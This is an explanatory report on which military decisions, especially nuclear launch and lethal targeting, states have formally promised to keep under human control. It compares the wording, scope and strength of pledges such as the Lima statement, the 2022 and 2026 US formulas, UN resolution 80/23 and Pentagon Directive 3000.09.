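# Which decisions states have formally reserved for humans, and whether the reservations hold

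## What does it mean to reserve a decision for humans?

A state reserves a decision for humans when it publicly commits, in a statement, policy or law, to having a person make that decision. The best-known reservations concern nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) lists commitments from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and similar statements from India and Pakistan. For conventional weapons, the United States has a written policy on human judgment in the use of force. Governments wrote most of these texts recently, as their armed forces brought artificial intelligence into military operations. But the practice is older. In 1948, when the issue was which human would decide, the US National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons to "the Chief Executive".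 *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists) dates the president's sole authority over nuclear use to that paper.

A government can fully comply with a rule that reserves a decision for humans and still gain nothing from it. The standard example comes from the British campaign group Article 36, which in 2014 described a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. A human makes every decision to fire, as the rule requires, but the weapon would hit the same targets if the light's signal fired it directly. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, discusses this example in *The End of the Loop* and complains that the term "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the human contributes, so someone asleep at the switch still counts.

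Whether a promise escapes this problem depends a good deal on what counts as "the decision", because large military decisions come in steps.

### Two decisions, step by step

An American nuclear launch in response to an incoming attack, for example, begins with warning, when infrared satellites detect missile launches and ground radars track the missiles. The next step is assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a system that combines these readings to establish whether an attack is really happening. The system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so a fault in one sensor is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

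The president now joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers, who describe the attack and explain the options. Many options are prepared in advance, reportedly as war plans in a satchel that a military aide carries. If there is time, the president can ask Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, to prepare another. The president then chooses an option, authenticates the order with personal codes from a card, and sends it to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons for launch.

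All this has to fit inside the flight time of a missile. From Russian territory that is around 30 minutes, and from a submarine nearer the coast perhaps half as long. Some analysts, according to the Congressional Research Service, estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Nobody has to concur, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. (Not every launch would be so hurried. The president could hold back and rely on submarines that survive the attack, or could use nuclear weapons first, in which case no incoming missile sets the deadline.)

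In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read plainly, those words cover only the order itself. Software could classify the radar tracks, estimate the probability of an attack and rank the war plans without breaking the promise. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 goes further, committing to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. That includes steps before and after the order, but only those that someone judges critical. The difference matters because a president with ten minutes to decide has almost no means of checking the assessment, so the order can be only as sound as the warning it is based on.

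An air strike usually involves more people. Intelligence staff detect something, identify it and build a file on why it matters. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, national intelligence agencies then vet the file by checking the evidence, and staff validate the target by asking whether it is still worth striking and whether an attack would comply with the law of war. Different parts of the force nominate targets, and a staff team merges the nominations into one prioritised list. The joint force commander approves all or part of the list. Tasking orders go out, the flying units check coordinates and aim points again, and an aircraft releases the weapon. Targets that turn up too late for the plan go through a compressed version of the process, called dynamic targeting.

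Before a strike is approved, staff also estimate the harm to civilians. Briefing slides on targeting by Van Hoofstat (2018) describe five levels of estimate, the fifth of which calls for a casualty figure. One sample target, a headquarters, carries the entry "D:250, N:12", apparently 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and the restriction "Night time attack only". A commander who approves that strike is relying on the estimate of 12, and careful thought at the moment of approval will not correct it if it is wrong. A Pentagon manual quoted in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) warns that carelessness in target development, which also comes before approval, can bring "negative strategic repercussions".

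A promise that a human will decide on each strike covers the commander's approval, or perhaps the pilot's release of the weapon. It doesn't specify who or what finds the target, proposes it and estimates the casualties. Automation has been moving into those steps. DiNapoli describes three tools that the US Army tried out in 2020. One compiled sensor data, the next recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and the last matched targets to weapons. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, based on internal documents that Bloomberg saw, that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software for the same part of the targeting process.

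Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, counts layers of review, and the delay and friction they cause, among the natural limits on how readily a force turns destructive capacity into strikes. Somebody might also notice a mistake during these slower steps, so speeding up the process can remove a chance to catch it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe the human's role in terms of a "loop", meaning one cycle of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

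Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on which process is being described. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead, which the driver only watches.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the full wording, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous. The same aircraft could fly with an operator who only supervises it or with one who approves each engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius,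 a drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call on each engagement.

Decision-support systems are software that detects, ranks, predicts or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The three Army tools from 2020 are examples. They are not weapons, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not govern them, DiNapoli reports.

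In pre-delegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to act under stated conditions without a new order. A human has still decided, but before knowing the facts of the case. Switching on an autonomous weapon is similar, except that a machine takes the subordinate's place.

### How hard each promise is to undo

Governments make these promises in instruments of very different strength. The table lists the instruments roughly from hardest to easiest to undo, using the American system for the domestic ones.

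| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that join | The parties together; one party can usually withdraw | New START, on US and Russian nuclear forces |
| Statute | Those the law names | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | AI clause in the defence act for fiscal 2025 |
| Presidential memorandum | The executive branch | The sitting president | 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI |
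| Department directive | The department's own organisations | The department's leaders, or the president through them | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 |
| Posture review | The administration, as a matter of policy | That administration or the next | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 |
| Joint statement | The governments that make it, politically | Any of them | Biden and Xi, 2024 |
| Summit declaration | The states that endorse it, politically | Any of them, for itself | "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, 2024 |
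| Speech | The speaker's government, by reputation only | The next speaker | Indian foreign secretary, February 2026 |

Most of the nuclear pledges on the Arms Control Association's list sit in the lower half.

A high place in the table does not guarantee that a reservation will hold. The New START treaty expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Statutes also vary in strength. Congress had repeated a minimum of 400 deployed intercontinental missiles in each yearly defence act since fiscal 2017, and in the fiscal 2026 act it wrote the number into the permanent US Code. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes this change as entrenching the requirement. The Federation's *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* says it is unresolved whether Congress has any power to limit the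 president's authority to launch nuclear weapons.

The weapons directive shows how quickly a middle-ranking policy document can change. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in 2023, replacing the 2012 version, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. She did not need a vote in Congress. The 2026 presidential memorandum then gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, reports concern among congressional Democrats that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input. Congress can respond by passing a law, and drafts of the defence act for fiscal 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

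How easily a promise can be repealed is a poor predictor of how long it will last. The U.S. president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons rests largely on policy tradition, yet it has lasted longer than many treaties.

### Four questions to put to any reservation

What a reservation amounts to depends on which step it covers, what the human must do, whom it binds, and who can check that it is followed.

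A single word can determine which step of a decision is reserved for humans. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" targets. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines them as those that "identify, select, or engage" targets, so a weapon that only identifies targets by itself would also count.

The usual standards for what the human must do are loose. The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige anyone to approve each attack. Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. In 2016 American diplomats defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. It does differ between a missile-defence battery and a sniper, but the vague wording leaves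 an outsider with little to hold a commander to. DiNapoli proposes a firmer test, under which human control is meaningful if a person can still understand and shape the outcome. The person at the fire button fails this test, and so, probably, does an officer who sees only a recommendation and a countdown.

A text often binds fewer actors than its subject suggests. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the Pentagon's directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

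Verification is the weakest part of these reservations. The Arms Control Association finds no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the human-in-the-loop principle. For conventional weapons, Human Rights Watch has had to urge the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous systems transparent.

### Two kinds of erosion

A reservation can weaken in two ways. Formal erosion happens when a government rewrites the promise in weaker terms, replaces it or withdraws it. If the text is public, anyone can compare the old version with the new. Erosion in practice happens when the text stays the same but the human's role shrinks. The approving officer might get more recommendations per hour, have less time for each, or lose the independent information needed to refuse one.

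Some of the pressure toward the second kind comes from commanders. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that warns of missile attack on North America, told senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, so that decisions could come at "the speed of relevance". The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 mentions the loop, so DiNapoli goes too far in writing that it appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. But the weapons directive does not mention it, and a conventional system could make the change O'Shaughnessy described without any amendment to the directive. By September 2026 critics at a hearing in Washington were warning that even target checks might not keep up, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

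Practice can also be stricter than the written rule. Operators of the Altius reportedly approve each engagement, although the directive does not require it. That approval rests only on habit or a standing order, so a commander could end it without changing the directive.

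## What have nuclear-armed states promised about nuclear launch?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly, in varying terms, that humans will keep control over nuclear weapons or their use. The Arms Control Association quotes all seven in a list it last reviewed in July 2026. The list has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

The seven states' promises vary in scope. Some cover only the order to use nuclear weapons. Others also cover the warning that prompts the order and the crews who carry it out. A few are so general that it is hard to identify any step they cover.

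### How the pledges came about

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that the US Congress created to study the technology, recommended that key states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The oldest pledge on the Arms Control Association's list is from the UK government's defence AI strategy of June 2022. The government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. It also encouraged the other nuclear powers to make similar commitments.

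In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They made the commitment in a joint working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states and under which the other members forgo nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 uses the phrase "a human 'in the loop'" instead of "human control and involvement", and applies the rule to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

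The United States then urged Russia and China to make the same commitment. Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told an online briefing that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control and that Britain and France had done the same. He said the US "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. In the summer of 2024, Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the US National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". By then the White House had disclosed that China refused to commit itself, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

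The next attempt came at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. Its outcome document, the non-binding "Blueprint for Action", contains the 2022 formula almost word for word, with a remark that human control is "especially crucial" for decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States had dropped a similar sentence from its own multinational declaration on military AI the year before. Of the 100 countries present, 60 adopted the Blueprint. They included the United States, Britain and France, according to a policy briefing by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Pakistan also adopted it, which makes this the only pledge on the list that a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT shares with those three. China did not adopt it, and Russia was not invited, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

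On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association includes these words in its entries for both countries, and the UN General Assembly has since described them as affirmed by both governments. According to the Future of Life Institute, the two presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve their safety.

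A likely reason China accepted the Lima sentence after refusing the one in Seoul is that the Lima sentence is narrower. It doesn't mention "informing" or "executing", so it places no limit on AI in early warning or war planning. But the Seoul Blueprint covered military AI in general, and China may have had objections unrelated to nuclear weapons.

The table lists the pledges roughly by date and quotes the key words of each. The wording comes from the Arms Control Association, and the Russian quotation is an unofficial machine translation.

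| Date | Who and where | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | No step named, but "at all times" |
| August 2022 | US, Britain and France, NPT working paper | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Warning, advice, order, transmission and launch, where "critical" |
| October 2022 | US, Nuclear Posture Review | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical" | The same, for starting and ending nuclear use |
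| September 2024 | 60 states, Seoul "Blueprint for Action" | "human control and involvement for all actions critical" | The same as in August 2022 |
| November 2024 | US and China, Lima statement | "human control over the decision to use" | The order |
| Fiscal 2025 | US, defence act, Section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution" | Everything after the order |
| After December 2024 | Pakistan, submission to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The order |
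| November 2025 | China, arms control white paper | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | None named |
| February 2026 | India, speech in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Any nuclear decision, including the order |
| 2026 | Russia, report to the NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | None named |
| 2026 | France, report to the NPT conference | Refers back to the pledge of August 2022 | As in August 2022 |
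| May 2026 | US, report to the NPT conference | "in all cases", "informing and executing" | Warning, advice, order, transmission and launch |

Section 1638 is the only statute in the table.

### Which steps the words reach

The difference between "the decision to use" and "informing and executing" is easiest to see with some imaginary systems.

Suppose software assesses the warning and ranks the president's options, with no analyst checking any of it. The Lima statement permits this as long as the president makes the choice, and so does Section 1638, which concerns only what happens after that choice. It would breach the August 2022 formula if those steps are "critical" to informing the decision. It is hard to see how they could not be when the president has only minutes to decide, but each government judges that for itself. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines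 on how armed forces may use AI tools in nuclear operations.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes an international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in "the authorization or execution" of a launch. That consensus would not prevent a machine from generating the options leaders choose from. Kimball worries that leaders under pressure could receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative ways to respond.

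If the president decided with the best human advice available, and software then checked the codes, assigned the targets and fired the missiles without any crew, this would not conflict with the Lima statement either. It would conflict with Section 1638 and with the 2022 formula, since firing a missile is certainly critical to executing the decision.

A third system is harder to classify. In peacetime, a leader instructs a computer to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the capital and all communication with the leadership is lost. This is pre-delegation with a machine in place of the subordinate. The leader could say that he made the decision himself, only early, and the Lima sentence does not clearly rule this out because it does not say when the human must decide. The American statute handles the case better because it calls for human actions in executing the order, and in this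 system nobody acts at that stage.

The Lima promise, the only nuclear pledge China and the United States share, reserves only the decision to launch for humans. That decision matters a great deal, and a launch that no human ordered would violate every text that mentions a decision. But armed forces seem much more likely to want software for warning and planning than for giving the order. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are already racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control to process more information faster. They can do much of that without breaking the Lima promise.

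### What the human must do, and which human

Most of the pledges use the word "control", and none of the quoted passages defines it. The exceptions are worth a closer look.

The phrase "positive human actions" in Section 1638 is the most concrete wording in these promises. On a natural reading, it means that someone has to do something, such as turn a key or enter a code, before the order takes effect. Watching an automatic process with the ability to interrupt it would not be enough. In the terms used for weapons generally, the phrase means a human in the loop rather than merely on the loop. However, Congress only declared it the policy of the United States that the use of AI "should not compromise" this principle. That describes what ought to happen, and is milder than the outright legal ban on AI launch decisions that some members of Congress have proposed.

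The British phrase, "human political control", is more about which human has control. A launch that a general ordered without the prime minister would be under human control but would still break this promise. The British text openly allows that AI may well be in the strategic systems, but it doesn't say how much of the prime minister's information may come from software. Britain has since signed up to the stricter formula twice, in August 2022 and in Seoul, so this gap in its own strategy matters less.

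Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment have "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, and that its highest military and political leaders keep strict oversight. This wording allows machines a lesser role at any step, and it would be difficult to prove that Russia had broken it. In earlier comments to the UN on military AI generally, Russia called human control "an important constraint" and said that the human who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. It also objected to putting "meaningful human control" and several similar terms into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

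In a submission to the UN, Pakistan noted that "some states have publicly committed to retaining meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, said that it supports the principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. None of the other pledges on the Arms Control Association's list contains the word "meaningful", so Pakistan credited other governments with a stronger promise than they had made. Strictly speaking, the submission expresses support for a principle. Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint is a commitment that more plainly covers its own weapons.

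China's white paper of November 2025 calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility". A leader can be responsible for a launch without having had a real chance to assess it, so responsibility does not guarantee control. The same sentence also requires human control of "all relevant weapons systems" to prevent "unauthorized actions". This would rule out a weapon that fires without permission, but it has little bearing on a launch that leaders authorise because of a machine's false alarm. The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, although they are presumably among the relevant systems. The Lima statement is still the best text for a specific Chinese promise on nuclear use.

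India's promise is the shortest. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" makes this promise wider than the Lima sentence, because it also covers raising the alert level or moving warheads closer to their missiles, either of which could start a crisis. But like the Lima sentence, it doesn't cover the information on which people base their decisions.

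### The American sentence in 2022 and 2026

The Trump administration included a reworded version of the American pledge in its national report to the NPT conference in May 2026. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the existing policy, and in substance it probably is. The table compares the two versions phrase by phrase.

| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 |
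|---|---|
| "maintain" | "retain – in all cases –" |
| "a human 'in the loop'" | "a human 'in the loop'" |
| "for all actions critical to informing and executing" | "for informing and executing" |
| "decisions by the President" | "the President's decisions" |
| "to initiate and terminate" | "to initiate or terminate" |
| "nuclear weapon employment" | "nuclear weapons employment" |

Most of the changes are stylistic. Replacing "and" with "or" only clarifies that the rule applies to each kind of decision separately. Only the addition of "in all cases" and the removal of "all actions critical to" could matter.

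The 2026 sentence can be read as stronger than the 2022 one. In 2022 the government kept a human in the loop only for critical actions, so an official could declare a step non-critical and automate it. The 2026 sentence has no such exception, and "in all cases" suggests there are no others, such as for a launch under extreme time pressure.

One can also read the newer sentence as weaker. Under the older one, if ten actions are critical to informing the president, each of the ten needs a human in the loop. The newer one requires a human in the loop "for informing" the president, and a single officer who reads out a briefing written by software might be enough. The phrase "in all cases" doesn't rule this out, because it most naturally means on every occasion, which leaves open how many steps need a human each time.

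The sentence does not make clear which reading is right. The term "in the loop" adds to the difficulty because it comes from the firing of weapons. The Arms Control Association uses a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human operator must select and authorise the specific targets. That definition is easy to apply to executing an order, where there is something to authorise, but hard to apply to informing a president, because a satellite detects a missile without anyone's authorisation. A human in the loop of "informing" could be an analyst who checks the raw data, or an officer who forwards the result.

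### The UN resolution that the nuclear powers would not support

In 2025 Mexico gave the nuclear-armed states a chance to vote for the principle. Its draft resolution, L.56, dealt with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Mexican delegate introduced it on 30 October in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, and said it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

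Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute of international studies, calls it unsurprising that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

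On its face, the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) asks for what most of these states had already promised. The Assembly first warns that AI could reduce human oversight, distort decision-making and shorten the time to respond. It takes note of the Lima statement and the "informing and executing" formula, which it attributes only to France and Britain, although the United States had joined them. It "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI, but resolutions of this kind are not binding. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into effect and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, about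 how they implement those policies.

On 31 October, France explained the votes that it, Britain and the United States cast against resolution L.56. The only reason given in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) is that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeat their own commitment in the full 2022 wording.

This explanation is rather thin. The resolution has a paragraph on benefits, although it deals mainly with AI for verifying disarmament. Other states had the same complaint but did not vote against the resolution. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour, though it said the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear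 war. Australia also voted in favour. It wanted more balance too, but thought the resolution sent an important signal about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Russia gave more and better reasons. Its delegate argued on 30 October that separating AI in nuclear systems from wider strategic stability is counterproductive, and that such sensitive matters belong mainly in talks among the states that have the weapons. The delegate also called the initiative premature because states have no shared understanding of what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. The point about definitions is fair. Even Switzerland complained that the text does not take account of the specifics of ensuring human control in the nuclear field. But Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for human judgment is at least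 as open to interpretation as anything in the resolution.

Israel and North Korea, the two states without a pledge on the Arms Control Association's list, both spoke on 30 October, but neither mentioned L.56. Israel explained its votes on two Middle East resolutions and on the nuclear ban treaty. North Korea defended its status as a nuclear power, which it described as irreversible and written into its constitution.

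A state might promise human control and then vote against a resolution that demands it for two reasons. Both are guesses from the texts, since none of the three Western governments gave either in public. First, a state may want to interpret its promise itself. A government that writes its own pledge decides what "critical" means and whether a given system complies. A common text gives other governments a basis for asking questions, and this one invites nuclear-weapon states to report on their "implementation mechanisms". Second, a state may object to the resolution's scope. The Western formula applies to critical actions, while the Assembly asks for human control over whole command, control and communications systems, which include a large amount of routine equipment.

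The resolution also refers four times to the period "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The phrase is common in UN disarmament debates, and the three Western states say they share the goal. In the same statement, they objected to disarmament language in several other drafts, but not in L.56.

The United States also voted against a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare reports that the American delegation said the broader text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance of AI. Perhaps Washington would have rejected any UN text on military AI in 2025. But that can't explain why Britain and France voted against the nuclear resolution, since they neither opposed the broader one nor abstained on it.

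Egypt voted in favour but was the most openly disappointed. Its delegate said that the text had given up much of its ambition during the negotiations, and that despite Mexico's efforts to find common ground the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". The concessions did not win over any nuclear powers.

None of this withdraws a pledge. The Western three repeated theirs when they explained their vote, and in the following months India made its statement in Geneva and Russia included its sentence in its report to the NPT conference. Governments have readily promised human control in their own words but have shown much less interest in a common version. According to the Future of Life Institute, the expert dialogue that the five NPT nuclear powers have sponsored since 2009 does not cover AI and nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research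 Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the UN effort as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal joint commitment to effective human control, ideally a binding one.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. States without nuclear weapons have also continued to press the issue in other forums. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended their first review conference by calling on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

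## What have states reserved in the conventional use of force?

The nuclear pledges that mention a decision reserve the order to use the weapon for a person. Governments have promised much less about conventional weapons. The United States, France, Britain, Germany, Japan, China, Russia, Israel and India have each set or accepted some limit on autonomous weapons, but none of the positions described below commits a government to having a person approve every attack.

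### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed of these policies. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, set rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The department replaced it in 2023 with a new version under the same title and number. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to stay in the loop, though people often describe it in those ways.

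Both versions divide weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects them itself. A semi-autonomous weapon's software can still search for targets, identify them, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. Even a missile that locks on to its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it likely that nothing else will be in view when the seeker switches on.

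Weapons in both classes must meet the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The standard mainly requires designers to make such judgment possible. It doesn't specify how much judgment a person must exercise, when, or about which target. Neither version defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon in 2023 for keeping the phrase without clarifying it. A commander who picks an area, a type of target and a time limit before launching has exercised some judgment, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

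The directive's real constraint is procedural. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service it needs a second approval, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that

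- the design allows appropriate human judgment,
- the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for new instructions,
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets,
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the setting means starting again.

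Semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones are exempt from this review. A supervised system is exempt if it defends a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack and fires only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The exemption also covers supervised systems that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels from such equipment, and those that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some jammers do. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for all other weapons "in cases of urgent military need".

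The directive bans no class of weapon, because the officials have the power to approve any of them. Nor does it require a human in the loop, because it defines a kind of weapon that works without one and sets out how to get that weapon approved. The belief in a ban may come partly from the 2012 wording, which let supervised defensive systems skip the review "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Under that wording, a weapon that selects people as targets would still have gone to the senior officials, who could have approved it.

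### What changed between 2012 and 2023

A defense official described the 2023 version as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). But Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, calls it the first major policy update since 2012 in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). Experts told Breaking Defense that the new version, which grew from 15 pages to 24, adds a flow chart, a working group and ethical principles but no major new limits. A comparison of the two texts mostly supports their view, though some of the small changes matter.

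| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the weapon | "human operator" | "operator", defined as "a person" |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation of tanks counts, a model of tank does not |
| Defensive systems that skip the review | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also networked defences, and those protecting drones and uncrewed vessels |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule, but any autonomous mode brings the weapon under review |
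| What testing must do | "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Who can request a waiver | Three senior officials together | Any one of four |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | No exception mentioned |

Removing the word "human" doesn't change the meaning, because an operator is still a person. The new definition of a target group is stricter. It rules out an argument a manufacturer could have made in 2012, that "every tank of this model in the valley" was a specific group the operator had selected, so the weapon was only semi-autonomous and could skip the review.

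In the other direction, more defensive systems now skip the review and a waiver is easier to request. The change on legal review is probably less serious than it looks, because another paragraph still requires legal reviews whenever the services buy or modify such weapons, and the waiver clause does not cover that paragraph. The change to the rule on lost communications is harder to judge. The rule dealt with a drone that loses its radio link to jamming and then starts choosing its own targets. In 2012 the rule was a condition for skipping the review, so the senior officials could arguably have approved such a drone even then, and they certainly can now.

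The 2023 version of the directive also explicitly excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", which confirms that it does not cover decision-support software. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

### How other governments word their limits

Most other governments draw the line at "full" autonomy, and several define it so that hardly any real weapon would cross it.

In a 2021 opinion, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. The committee understood a fully autonomous weapon to be one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework its users have set, and can act without commanders assessing the situation. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed at the United Nations that governments outlaw weapons "operating completely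 outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate everything short of that.

Germany's 2021 coalition agreement similarly rejects lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely removed from human control, and promises to work for an international ban on them. German diplomats had used an even narrower definition at the UN talks in 2018, saying that an autonomous weapon must be able to learn and develop self-awareness. No weapon could do this, so a ban based on that definition would have had no effect.

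A June 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain avoids the word "full" in describing what it opposes. The human involvement can be live supervision or setting the system's operating limits beforehand. Japan told the UN talks in 2019 that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that meaningful human control over lethal weapons was essential. Of these nine governments, Japan comes closest to endorsing "meaningful human control" as a requirement, although it did not say what would count as such control.

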